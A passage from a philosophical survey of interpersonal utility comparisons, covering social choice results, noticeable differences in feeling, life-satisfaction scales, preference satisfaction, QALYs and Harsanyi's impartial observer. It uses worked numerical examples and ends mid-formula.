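Compromises between the two tend to need more information. One is to multiply utilities instead of adding them, which favours equal distributions. A then scores 10 and D scores 12. But if we add 5 to everyone's utility, the ranking reverses, with A scoring 90 and D scoring 77. The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as a life barely worth living. Blackorby and Bossert show that with such a zero, further rules pass the test, including one that adds the square roots of positive utilities. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that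 even when levels and units are comparable, a planner cannot respond to a range of concerns about distribution.

### Comparability as an assumption

None of these results establishes that people's utilities are comparable. Under the rule in the fourth row of the table, a planner adds utilities if their units are comparable, but to apply it to Ana and Ben she must first know how many units of Ben's utility one unit of Ana's is worth. Fleurbaey and Hammond (2004), in *Interpersonally comparable utility*, count it as a serious defect of the approach that "the informational basis was assumed to be exogenously given". Defenders of the approach partly concede this. In their survey *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) describe a preparation stage at which an observer selects comparable utilities, and they accept that other people may disagree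 with her selection.

The objection seems right, but the results are still useful. They show, for example, that anyone who thinks we can compare people's utility levels but not their utility units can't consistently recommend adding up utilities. This holds wherever the comparisons come from.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to fill the gap by looking for a shared unit in people's preferences. In the simplest case, there is a good whose value to each person doesn't depend on what else they have, so one more unit of it can serve as a unit of everyone's utility. They extend this idea to more abstract changes and prove that a planner who uses such a unit and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must add utilities. They don't claim that the unit measures how strongly anyone feels. Often several units fit the same preferences. For people who follow expected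 utility theory, as Ana and Ben do, Harsanyi's sum and zero-one scaling both qualify, and choosing between them requires further economic or moral arguments.

### Rough comparisons and partial rankings

So far a planner could either compare any two people's levels or units exactly, or not compare them at all, but neither describes our situation very well. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives the example of Zara, who is healthy and safe, as are her family and friends, and Juan, who is in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off, but if their circumstances were similar, we might have no idea who was.

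Pivato therefore assumes an incomplete ranking of levels, covering combinations of a kind of mind and a physical condition. The ranking must agree with each person's preferences about their own condition. Also, for any two people, whatever condition the first is in, there must be some condition that would leave the second clearly better off than the first, and another that would leave the second clearly worse off. All other comparisons may be missing.

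He argues that we already make such comparisons when we think about our own lives. Someone who judges that she was happier at university than at school is comparing two versions of herself with different desires and beliefs. Someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy makes a similar comparison. This is some evidence that differences in psychology don't make comparison impossible, although she can remember her own past experiences but not another person's.

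To get a collective ranking of risky options from rough comparisons, Pivato in effect considers every utility scale compatible with those comparisons. One option ranks above another if its average utility is higher on all of these scales. If it is higher on some and lower on others, the two options remain unranked. Sen proposed a similar model in 1970.

For Ana and Ben, each compatible scale corresponds to a value of w. Suppose we are confident only that Ana's 10-unit gain from C to A is worth between 8 and 12.5 of Ben's units, so w lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Throughout that range, A has a higher total than B, and A, B and C all have higher totals than D. But A beats C only if w is above 0.9, and B beats C only if w is above 1, so we can't rank C against A or B. The table below shows how many of the six pairs of options we can rank as the range narrows.

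| Possible values of w | Pairs we can rank | Pairs we can't |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive number | A above B | The other five |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | A above B, C above D | A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | A above B, A above D, B above D, C above D | A and C, B and C |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | A above B, A above C, A above D, B above D, C above D | B and C |
| Exactly 1 | All six, with B and C tied | None |

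The first row is what the Pareto principle alone provides, so even a wide range for w adds something. If we are sure that the rich man's multiplier is at most three, below the threshold of about four, we can recommend the transfer between him and the poor man without knowing the multiplier exactly. Pivato expects that a range would also settle many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

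Pivato offers two interpretations of the gaps. There may be a fact about whether Ana or Ben is better off that we don't know, or there may be no such fact unless the difference is large. In the first case, better evidence about Ana and Ben could narrow the range of w until it excluded 0.9, which would settle the choice between A and C. In the second, the range might never get that narrow, and a group that has to choose would need some other reason for picking a particular w.

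## Comparing happiness, satisfied preferences or objective goods

The kind of evidence that bears on w depends on what it means to help someone. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of welfare. On the hedonic account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On the preference account, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. On the objective-good account, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever they feel or want.

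Suppose someone claims that moving the group from C to A helps Ana more than it hurts Ben. On the hedonic account, this is true if her feelings improve by more than his worsen. On the preference account, it is true if the move satisfies her preferences by more than it frustrates his. On the objective-good account, it is true if she gains more of the goods on the list than he loses, weighted by importance. A planner would need a different common unit for each account.

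### Noticeable differences in feeling

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth, one of the economists Robbins criticised, proposed the smallest noticeable change in pleasure as a unit of feeling. People cannot detect smaller changes, so only a limited number of noticeable steps separate any two feelings. Edgeworth treated all these steps as equal, within a person and between people: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists had already studied the smallest detectable change in physical stimuli. They call it the just noticeable difference, and typically define it as the smallest increase a person identifies correctly 75% of the time.

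Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, explain why we can learn more about a person from the differences she notices than from her ranking. In an example they take from Duncan Luce, a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, so she is indifferent between any cup and one with a single grain more. If indifference carried over from cup to cup, she would also be indifferent between no sugar and a whole spoonful, but she isn't. In Luce's model, she prefers one cup to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold. Every utility function that fits her choices with this threshold gives the same number of whole threshold-sized steps between two cups.

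Suppose the smallest change Ana notices is 0.5 on her lottery scale, and the smallest Ben notices is 0.3 on his. In moving from A to C, Ana loses 10 units, which is 20 steps, and Ben gains 9 units, which is 30 steps. So w is 0.6 and C wins. If Ana noticed changes of 0.2, she would lose 50 steps, w would be 1.5 and A would win. This assumes a noticeable step is the same size all along the lottery scale. If it isn't, we have to count the steps directly, and the count may rank Ben's gains differently than the lotteries do.

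Edgeworth took it as a first principle that one person's smallest noticeable step in utility is worth the same as another's. Ng derived this in 1975 from a principle about majorities. Roughly, if at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for the group. People with no preference may still lose an amount too small for them to notice. So the group is better off if half of it gains slightly more than one step and the other half loses slightly less than one, and worse off if half gains slightly less than one step and the other half loses slightly more. When everyone's gain or loss is exactly one step, the group's welfare should stay the same.

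In a group of four people, Ana and Ben each gain a step while Carl and Dana each lose one, which leaves the group's welfare unchanged. Then Ana and Carl each gain a step while Ben and Dana each lose one, which again leaves welfare unchanged. Ana has now gained two steps, Dana has lost two, and Ben and Carl are back where they started. So a step for Ana must be worth as much as a step for Dana.

Argenziano and Gilboa point out that Ng's principle approves of taking a cent from someone who won't notice the loss and giving it to someone who will notice the gain, which they find deceptive. Their own axiom covers only changes to one person's situation, and it requires the group to prefer a change exactly when that person does. They also give the group its own threshold for preferring a change. If Ana's utility rises by exactly one step, her threshold for noticing a change, the group's total must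 also rise by exactly one group step. If it rose by less, the group would be indifferent to some improvements that she notices, and if it rose by more, the group would prefer some changes that she doesn't notice. The same is true of Ben, so one step for either of them adds the same amount to the total.

Counting steps gives sensible answers in many cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers don't. A starving person notices the first dollar, but someone who spends $500 a day probably doesn't notice one more. This supports the transfers that Robbins discussed, using a claim that psychologists could test.

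Someone who notices finer differences need not feel more strongly. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a group that has to divide an exquisite wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a novice. The connoisseur notices many steps in quality between the wines and the novice notices few, so a group that maximises the total number of steps gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They suggest that this seems unfair only because we think the novice could learn to appreciate good wine. In their model with two periods, drinking good wine now makes a person more sensitive to it later, so the group may give the novice some of it at the start. But if the novice's palate never improves, the connoisseur keeps getting most of the good wine.

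The problem also arises when nobody has special training. Suppose Ana and Ben have equally painful toothaches, but Ben is worse at telling one level of pain from another. He needs a larger change before he identifies it correctly 75% of the time, so fewer steps separate his toothache from no pain. Counting steps would give Ana priority because she is better at telling levels of pain apart. The 75% threshold is also a convention, and if Ana and Ben make different patterns of errors, a 90% threshold could give a different w. Noticeable differences are probably good evidence about w when people discriminate equally well, but we would have to establish separately that they do.

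### Life satisfaction scales

Most research on happiness asks people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. The ratings usually measure satisfaction with life, which is a judgement rather than a feeling, so a hedonist can treat them only as a rough guide to how happy people feel. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that evaluates ways of improving wellbeing, asks whether one person's 6/10 represents the same level of satisfaction as another's.

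Some people give higher numbers than others across the board, which makes levels hard to compare, and some spread their answers over more of the scale, which makes gains hard to compare. Suppose Ana would report 8 under A and 5 under C, while Ben would report 5 under A and 7 under C. At face value, Ana loses 3 points in moving from A to C and Ben gains 2, so A has the higher total. But if Ana uses two points for a change that Ben would describe with one, her loss is only 1.5 of his points and C has the higher total.

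Anchoring vignettes are one way to check whether people use a rating scale in the same way. Researchers describe the lives of fictional people and ask everyone to rate them on the same scale. If Ana gives a bleak life 2 and a comfortable one 8, and Ben gives them 3 and 6, then 6 of her points cover the same distance as 3 of his. Her 8 under A becomes a 6 on Ben's scale, and her 5 under C becomes 4.5. In lottery units, the raw ratings imply a w of 1.35 and the corrected ones a w of about 0.68.

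This works only if Ana and Ben have the same life in mind when they read a vignette. The economist Angus Deaton doubted that people do. They may differ in how well they can imagine the situation, or fill in the missing details from their own lives.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to avoid the problem with "calibration questions", whose true answer should be the same for everyone. Half were vignettes. The others had nothing to do with wellbeing and asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region of a fictional continent was. People answered on the same 0–100 slider that they used to rate their lives. Someone who rates every circle high may also rate her happiness high, and someone whose ratings of the circles are spread widely may also spread her ratings of good and bad years widely.

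The analysis covered 3,358 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who each answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about wellbeing. People who gave higher average ratings to the shapes also reported slightly higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.12. Since the darkness of a circle has no bearing on how someone's life is going, this suggests that people's general habits of using a slider affect their answers. For vignettes the correlation was 0.39, but this could be because people projected their own lives onto the descriptions.

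The correction treats each person's use of the scale as a shift and a stretch relative to the average respondent. It cut the variance in life satisfaction, and in each of the three other main measures, by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in people's answers, and only about one fifth from adjusting for differences in scale use. Those differences therefore account for roughly a tenth of the raw variance, or a little more.

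When the researchers related life satisfaction to 29 characteristics, such as income, age and marriage, the correction barely changed the results, but it mattered more for anxiety. People in different groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but less similarly around 55, near the average for the anxiety question.

As a check, they asked people to rate their height on the slider and state it in feet and inches. The coefficient linking the two, which would be 1 if the ratings tracked height perfectly, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after correction. Part of that improvement presumably comes from removing random error.

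These results are reassuring about many comparisons between large groups, but they don't help much with Ana and Ben. Benjamin and colleagues warn that corrected scores for a single person are biased and noisy when she has answered only a few calibration questions. Nearly 90% of the variance in stretch, the part of scale use that distorts gains, remained when they asked people again, typically after seven weeks, compared with about half for shift. General habits explained only about three fifths of the differences in scale use across the calibration questions, so someone may use a happiness scale in a way that her ratings of circles don't reveal. And even a perfect correction would establish only that Ana and Ben give the same number to the same described life, which could still feel better to one of them than to the other.

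### Can we compare average happiness?

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) raised an objection that applies to large groups too. Many surveys ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. We know the order of these answers but not how far apart they are. Suppose everyone in one town is pretty happy, while in another 30% are not too happy, 50% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy. If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, the first town is happier on average, by 1 to 0.9. If "very happy" scores 3 instead, the second town is happier, by 1.1 to 1.

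Researchers often avoid choosing scores by assuming that the happiness behind the answers follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that this assumption is enough to tell which group is happier only if the two curves have exactly the same variance. Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2, so the first group has the higher average. If everyone's true happiness were the exponential of their value on this scale, people would still be in the same order and could give the same answers, but the averages would be about 4.5 and 6, and the second group would be happier. As in Sen's framework, the order of people's levels doesn't determine how sums or averages compare.

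In an accompanying empirical paper, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known claims, including the U-shaped relation between happiness and age and the decline in women's happiness. None of them followed from the order of the answers alone. Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answer categories in the same way, assuming that some common scale makes happiness follow a bell curve. They rejected the hypothesis that the groups do so in every case they tested.

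One older reply is that these worries make no difference in practice, because an influential 2004 study by Frijters and Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that treating life satisfaction as ordinal or as cardinal led to much the same conclusions. But Fabian et al. (2024) show that the standard methods for the two cases rest on closely related assumptions. The ordinal method assumes a bell curve, and if the reported answers also follow one, this implies that people space their answers evenly. The similar results are therefore weak evidence of even spacing.

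A better reply is to measure how unevenly people space their answers and check which findings still hold. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures from even spacing in its experiments, then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Departures of this size seldom changed whether something appeared to raise or lower wellbeing, but they made the relative sizes of the effects unreliable.

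This answers Bond and Lang's objection for many claims in the literature, but not for the comparison between A and C, which depends on how large Ana's loss is relative to Ben's gain.

Uneven scale use can also be systematic. Some people use only a few points on the scale, perhaps the two ends and the middle. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this greatly affects results and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict it. He concludes that earlier work consistently underestimated how much extra income adds to life satisfaction.

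### Satisfying more of a preference

These problems with feelings don't affect the preference account, which holds that Ben is better off under C simply because he prefers it. But comparing his gain with Ana's loss requires a common measure of how far each option satisfies a person's preferences, and choices between lotteries don't provide one.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the preference account permits only one way of comparing people's utility, and that this way is unacceptable. He takes utility to be only a representation of preference, so a utility number marks a position in someone's ranking and doesn't measure anything she has more or less of.

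If we know only people's rankings, he argues, we can distinguish just three positions: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. Counting how many options rank below the one a person has is a poor way to refine this, because the count depends on how finely we describe the options, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many above and below any option in the middle. The count also depends on which options the person happens to have imagined, which seems morally irrelevant.

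Lottery utilities don't help us compare people's preference satisfaction if they have no upper or lower limit, since everyone is then infinitely far from both ends. If they do have limits, Hausman holds that we must set the bottom of each person's ranking to 0 and the top to 1. Other supporters of this zero-one rule have argued that it is fair. He argues instead that someone at the very bottom has none of her preferences satisfied, so nobody can have less preference satisfaction. If we insist that Ana's worst outcome is worse than Ben's, we must be thinking of something other than satisfied preferences, such as how bad she feels.

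Hausman's rule uses everything a person has conceived of, which may go far beyond A, B, C and D. Suppose the outcomes Ana can conceive of run from −40 to 60 on her lottery scale, and Ben's run from −10 to 40 on his. Her range is 100 and his is 50, so w is 0.5 and C wins. Now suppose Ana reads about a way of life so wonderful that it would be 160 on her scale. Her range doubles and w falls to 0.25. Option A, though unchanged, now puts her a quarter of the way up her range instead of halfway. Hausman accepts this consequence. The rule implies that being good at imagining bliss makes people worse off, while being good at imagining misery makes them better off.

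Earlier critics, including Sen and Rawls, had used cases like this against the zero-one rule, but Hausman uses them against the preference account of welfare. He argues that if welfare is preference satisfaction, the zero-one rule is the right way to compare people. Since the rule gives unacceptable comparisons, and morality can't do without comparisons, welfare must be something else. Many philosophers count only the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. Hausman agrees that this removes some of the odd results, because extravagant or extremely modest preferences may not be rational, but he still finds the rule implausible.

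In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) replied that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She added that if we reject every account of welfare that doesn't yield ethically acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other plausible accounts too. For instance, we might have to reject the hedonic account if counting noticeable steps were the only way to compare feelings.

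One could also deny that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad. If Ben cares passionately about how things turn out and Ana hardly cares, he seems to have more to lose. If caring passionately is a feeling, this brings in something besides preference. If it means being strongly motivated, it might belong in the preference account, but we can't use Ana's and Ben's choices to compare how strongly they are motivated. So Hausman's argument seems to succeed against the literal version of the account, and a looser version has no obvious method for making comparisons.

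The rule looks even stranger when applied to other species. In a discussion of Hausman's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as valuable as a human's. Another replied that this holds only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. That reply may work for bacteria, but it is harder to argue that mice have no such preferences.

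### Health and other objective goods

If welfare consists of objective goods, much of the evidence is easy to obtain. A stranger can check whether Ana has enough to eat, can read or can walk to work. Rawls proposed comparing people by primary goods such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who needs a wheelchair may get around much less than a neighbour with the same income. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do and be.

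If Ana has at least as much as Ben of every good on the list, and more of at least one, we can say she is better off without weighting the goods. Usually each person is ahead in some respect, so we have to decide how much, say, hearing matters relative to literacy. To add up gains, we must also decide whether the same improvement is worth as much to one person as to another.

Health economists have made these decisions for health, and the result is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Each state of health gets a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and we multiply the weight by the number of years a person spends in that state. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients. Surgery would raise Ana's health from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years, a gain of 3 QALYs. A drug would give Ben four more years of life at 0.5, a gain of 2. On this scale, the surgery would help Ana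 more than the drug would help Ben. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service on new treatments, uses QALYs to compare treatments for different diseases.

Researchers derive the weights from people's choices. For chronic back pain, they can ask people to choose between living with it and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If someone is indifferent between the two when the treatment has an 80% chance of success, the weight is 0.8. This is the lottery method, with death and full health in place of the person's own worst and best outcomes. Researchers can also ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with back pain. If the answer is eight, the weight is again 0.8.

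The QALY scale assumes that a year in full health is worth as much to Ana as to Ben, though neither method shows this. We can calculate w from that assumption. If an extra year in full health is worth 25 of Ana's lottery units and 20 of Ben's, treating those amounts as equal makes w 0.8, so C ranks first. Because the scale's end points are death and full health for everyone, Ana can no longer change w by imagining a more wonderful life. List's suggestion of equating the move from severe deprivation to having all one needs works in the same way.

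In practice, health agencies mostly don't use each patient's own weights. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers ask a sample of the public to value some of the possible health states, then estimate weights for the rest. Some states are rated worse than being dead. Everyone in the same state gets the same weight, even if Ana dreads pain and Ben dreads being unable to walk. QALYs therefore fit the objective-good account better than the preference account, although the weights come from people's preferences.

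The scale also assumes that twenty years with back pain count exactly twice as much as ten, and that an extra year counts the same for a child as for her grandmother. Its consequences for disabled people are the most controversial. Suppose two people will die without treatment and live ten years with it, but one of them has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.7. Saving the disabled person produces 7 QALYs and saving the other produces 10, yet many people think they have an equal claim to treatment. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up a research institute and barred it from using the cost per QALY as a threshold. The ban's wording refers to measures that discount the value of a life because of disability.

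Patients also tend to rate their own conditions less harshly than the general public does, partly because people adapt. A hedonist should take this as a reason to use the patients' ratings. On an objective-good account, the adaptation may not matter, because someone who has learned to live cheerfully without being able to walk still can't walk. The two accounts can therefore lead to different values of w from the same evidence.

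| Basis for comparison | What we can compare | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Noticeable differences in feeling | Gains and losses, but not levels | Each noticeable step is worth the same to everyone |
| Life satisfaction ratings | Levels, and gains less reliably; large groups better than two individuals | After correction, equal numbers mean equal satisfaction, and people space their answers evenly |
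| Preference rankings alone | Whether someone is at the top, at the bottom or in between | Everyone's top is equally good and everyone's bottom equally bad |
| Lottery utilities with upper and lower limits | Levels and gains | The same, and each person's range covers everything she can conceive of |
| A list of objective goods without weights | Levels, if one person has at least as much of everything | The list is correct |
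| QALYs | Levels and gains in health | A year in full health is worth the same to everyone, value is proportional to time, and one set of weights fits all |

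## Imagining oneself in another's place: extended sympathy and the impartial observer

People often compare lives by asking which one they would rather live. A woman might say that she would rather be her colleague Tom, with his bad back, than her colleague Julia, with her debts. This is an extended preference, a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another situation. Because it covers both lives, it could supply the comparison missing from Tom's and Julia's own preferences, which cover only their own lives.

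The philosopher Patrick Suppes used such preferences to build a theory of justice between two people. *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (Suppes 1966) defines a grading principle as a ranking of consequences that contains no cycles but may leave many pairs unranked. The Pareto principle is one example, and he thought any administrator who ignored it would be forced out of office. His own principle of justice also lets people trade places. One option is more just than another if their positions can be paired so that each position in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, and at least one is better, whoever occupies them.

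A judge will grade A above C if she would rather be Ana under A than Ben under C, and rather be Ben under A than Ana under C. This rule requires her only to rank the positions, without units. But if she thinks the best of the four positions is Ben's under C and the worst is Ana's under C, the rule gives no verdict.

Kenneth Arrow called judgements of this kind "extended sympathy" and discussed them in the 1963 edition of his book on social choice. In *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (2014), a translation of a 1978 article, Arrow interprets "Ana under A is better off than Ben under C" as a hypothetical choice between the two positions. A planner who can compare levels in this way can use maximin or leximin. Arrow found it ironic that this approach leads to Rawls's principle, because it compares people by utility, whereas Rawls compared them by primary goods.

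### Taking on the other person's tastes

When the woman imagines being Tom, she could keep her own tastes or take on his. An example adapted from *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) shows why this matters. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. On one menu, Makena gets meat and Laurence gets plain fish. On the other, Makena gets fish with lemon and Laurence gets meat. Both like lemon on fish, but not enough to change which dish they prefer.

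If each of them judges every plate by their own tastes, both will grade the second menu as more just, because it has a plate of meat, like the first, and a better plate of fish. But both prefer the first menu, where each gets their favourite dish. So Suppes's principle can conflict with the Pareto principle if people keep their own tastes when they imagine trading places.

Sen's 1970 remedy was to require anyone who imagines being Laurence to rank Laurence's positions as Laurence does. Harsanyi used a slightly weaker requirement, the principle of acceptance. He asked us to imagine that we were in the other person's position and "had his taste, his education, his social background, his cultural values". Makena then compares eating meat as herself with eating fish as Laurence, with his love of fish.

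This avoids the conflict but makes the comparison harder, since Makena has to judge a taste she doesn't have. Harsanyi admitted that we sometimes can't do this. If some people claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought few important decisions depend on cases like this.

### The impartial observer

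In 1953 Harsanyi used extended preferences to argue for utilitarianism. (The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar idea in 1945.) The argument has five steps:

1. An observer imagines that she is about to become one of the n people a decision affects, with an equal chance of being each. She will have that person's circumstances and tastes.
2. If she knew that she would be Ana, she would rank all options and lotteries as Ana does. This is the principle of acceptance.
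3. Her preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, even when the uncertainty is about who she will be. She therefore has a lottery utility for every position, such as "Ana under C".
4. By step 2, her utilities for Ana's positions are Ana's own utilities, multiplied by some positive number and shifted by a constant. The same is true of Ben's, with a multiplier and a constant that may be different.
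5. The value of an option to her is the average of her utilities for the n positions in it.

If the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. The relative weight w is the observer's multiplier for Ana divided by the observer's multiplier for Ben.

Suppose an observer called Ruth thinks being Ben under C is the best position and being Ana under C is the worst. We score these 100 and 0, and two more questions are enough to score the rest. We ask Ruth what chance of being Ben under C, with being Ana under C as the alternative, would be as good as being Ana under A, and she says 30%. We ask the same about being Ben under B, and she says 40%. Another observer, Omar, also says 40% for being Ben under B, but he says 80% for being Ana under A.

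| Position | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Ana under A or B | 30 | 80 |
| Ana under C | 0 | 0 |
| Ana under D | 6 | 16 |
| Ben under A | 46 | 46 |
| Ben under B | 40 | 40 |
| Ben under C | 100 | 100 |
| Ben under D | 76 | 76 |
| **Average for A** | 38 | 63 |
| **Average for B** | 35 | 60 |
| **Average for C** | 50 | 50 |
| **Average for D** | 41 | 46 |

Ruth values Ana's ten units at 30 points and Ben's ten units at 60, so w is 0.5 and she chooses C. Omar values Ana's ten units at 80 points and Ben's at 60, so w is about 1.33 and he chooses A.

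Harsanyi's aggregation theorem established only that a planner's ranking must correspond to some weights w. In the observer argument, the observer's extended preferences determine w. But Ruth and Omar both satisfy all five steps, so the argument yields one recommendation only if there is a reason for them to agree.

### Wanting to be someone else

It isn't obvious that anyone can prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers a woman called Sue Dean who was born in 1980. If someone's birth date is essential to who they are, Sue could not have been born in the first century BC, so asking her whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare means asking her to rank impossible states of affairs.

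Sue could treat the two lives as stories, but people's preferences about stories are different from their preferences about which life to live. She might prefer a novel about an addict's ruin and death to one about a contented accountant, though she would much rather be the accountant. She could also imagine having forgotten who she is, so that for all she knows she might be either person. Adler objects that she would then lack information about herself that a well-informed preference requires, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her.

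Greaves and Lederman think the difficulty is smaller than it looks. They use the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of spilt sugar around a supermarket. He straightened the sack in his own cart only when he realised "I am making a mess", which is a different belief from "John Perry is making a mess". In the same way, wanting to be Cleopatra is different from wanting it to be true that Sue Dean is Cleopatra. We can also prefer things that we know won't happen, as someone with an incurable illness can prefer to be cured. If this is right, Sue can have an extended preference without forgetting who she is.

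Their answer seems convincing, but it doesn't address another of Adler's objections. An observer who believes that thieves deserve punishment might therefore prefer being a thief who goes to prison to being one who escapes. His preference satisfies the definition, but it is not evidence that the imprisoned thief is better off.

Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. To rank two possible lives for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would want for Cleopatra's sake. She can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare the two of them she judges who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the original aim of deriving comparisons of welfare from preferences, because a belief that Cleopatra is better off already contains such a comparison. Adler's method could still be a sensible way to consult thoughtful people. Asking several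 doctors for a diagnosis can likewise provide good evidence without explaining what makes the diagnosis correct.

### Why observers might disagree

Harsanyi argued that all observers have the same extended preferences. Ana's tastes differ from Ben's because of their genes, education and experiences. In Harsanyi's account, the utility someone gets from a position depends only on the position and these causes, through psychological laws that are the same for everyone. He wrote this as an extended utility function V(A, R), where A is the position and R lists the person's characteristics. He accepted that we know little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. On Harsanyi's view, Ruth and Omar can't both be right about w.

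John Broome replied with an example that Greaves and Lederman retell. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, so she prefers an academic's life to a banker's. Neil values money more. Suppose the description of each life also includes the tastes of the person living it and what caused them. The banker, for example, loves earning money because of a specified upbringing. Olga still prefers the life of an academic who loves scholarship, because she doesn't much value having a high salary and loving it. Neil still prefers the banker's life.

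Harsanyi mistakenly assumed that adding a cause of people's preferences to the description of a life would remove that cause's influence on the person choosing. Olga's upbringing shaped her preferences about complete lives, including lives with other upbringings. Describing Neil's upbringing to her in detail doesn't give her Neil's preferences.

Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if V measured felt satisfaction. If it did, there could be one correct V whatever Olga and Neil prefer. But observers would then be estimating how satisfied other people feel, and would need evidence such as facial expressions or survey ratings.

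Without an argument that observers would agree, we have to combine their different views, and the result can depend on how we average them. Ruth thinks one of Ana's units is worth 0.5 of Ben's, and Omar thinks it is worth 1.33. The average is about 0.92, which favours A. If we instead average how many of Ana's units one of Ben's is worth, Ruth's 2 and Omar's 0.75 give 1.375. That makes w about 0.73, which favours C. Greaves and Lederman point out that combining extended preferences in general runs into difficulties related to Arrow's theorem.

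The disagreement also threatens step 2 of Harsanyi's argument. If Olga doesn't value a high salary even for someone who loves it, she may not rank Neil's possible lives as he does. But Greaves and Lederman show that we can't just drop the principle of acceptance. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer option x to option y. Everyone, including Ana and Ben, would rather be Ana under y than Ben under x, and would rather be Ben under y than Ana under x. If we respect both what each person wants for themselves and unanimous extended preferences, our rankings form a circle. Ana under x is better off than Ana under y, who is better off than Ben under x, who is better off than Ben under y, who is better off than Ana under x.

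The principle of acceptance prevents such circles by requiring Ana to rank Ben's positions as Ben does. But it seems that someone can be rational and well informed, by ordinary standards, without following this principle. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are not a promising way to rescue the preference account of welfare, because a theory built on them either overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves most comparisons between people open, or takes on other unattractive commitments.

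### Lottery utility and welfare

If all observers did agree with Omar, Harsanyi would say that A is best because it gives the highest average utility. But if Sen and Weymark are right that lottery utilities need not measure well-being, A may not give the highest average well-being.

Suppose the true welfare of each position is the square of Omar's number divided by 100. Being Ana is then worth 64 under A and 0 under C, while being Ben is worth about 21 under A and 100 under C. Average welfare is about 43 under A and 50 under C. Omar still picks A because he is cautious and accepts lower average welfare to avoid the risk of being Ana under C. He obeys all of Harsanyi's axioms, but his choices give extra weight to people who are badly off, and a utilitarian would reject that weighting.

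Arrow and Rawls had made a simpler complaint, that lottery utilities only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi answered that someone who obeys the axioms gets neither thrill nor dread from gambling itself, so if she refuses an even gamble, the possible loss must matter more to her than the possible gain. This answers the complaint, but Omar could be cautious about welfare without having any feelings about gambling.

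In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) credit several recent papers with rehabilitating lottery utilities as a measure of well-being, including one in which Greaves argues that welfare never had a definite scale of its own. Caradonna and Raines (2026) argue that expected utilities can share a unit, but their argument doesn't depend on that unit measuring welfare. Adler regards it as an open question whether lottery utilities measure well-being.

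How serious the objection is depends on whether differences in welfare have sizes independent of the choices people make under risk. It is serious for someone who thinks we could measure pleasure by counting noticeable steps, because she has a second scale to compare with Omar's, and the two may well disagree. Someone who doubts that any second scale exists will see "the square of Omar's number" as just another way of writing the same preferences. Omar chooses A in either case, and the dispute is over whether he can say that A does the most good.

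### Chances of being someone

If the group tosses a coin between A and C, Ana faces a real risk, but the chance of being Ana exists only in the observer's imagination. Harsanyi's observer treats the two kinds of chance alike. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, examine what happens if she treats them differently.

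They start with a formula from a companion paper. The observer works out each person's expected utility, applies an increasing function φ to it, and then averages over the people she might be:

V = the sum over all people of (chance of being that person) × φ(that person's expected utility).

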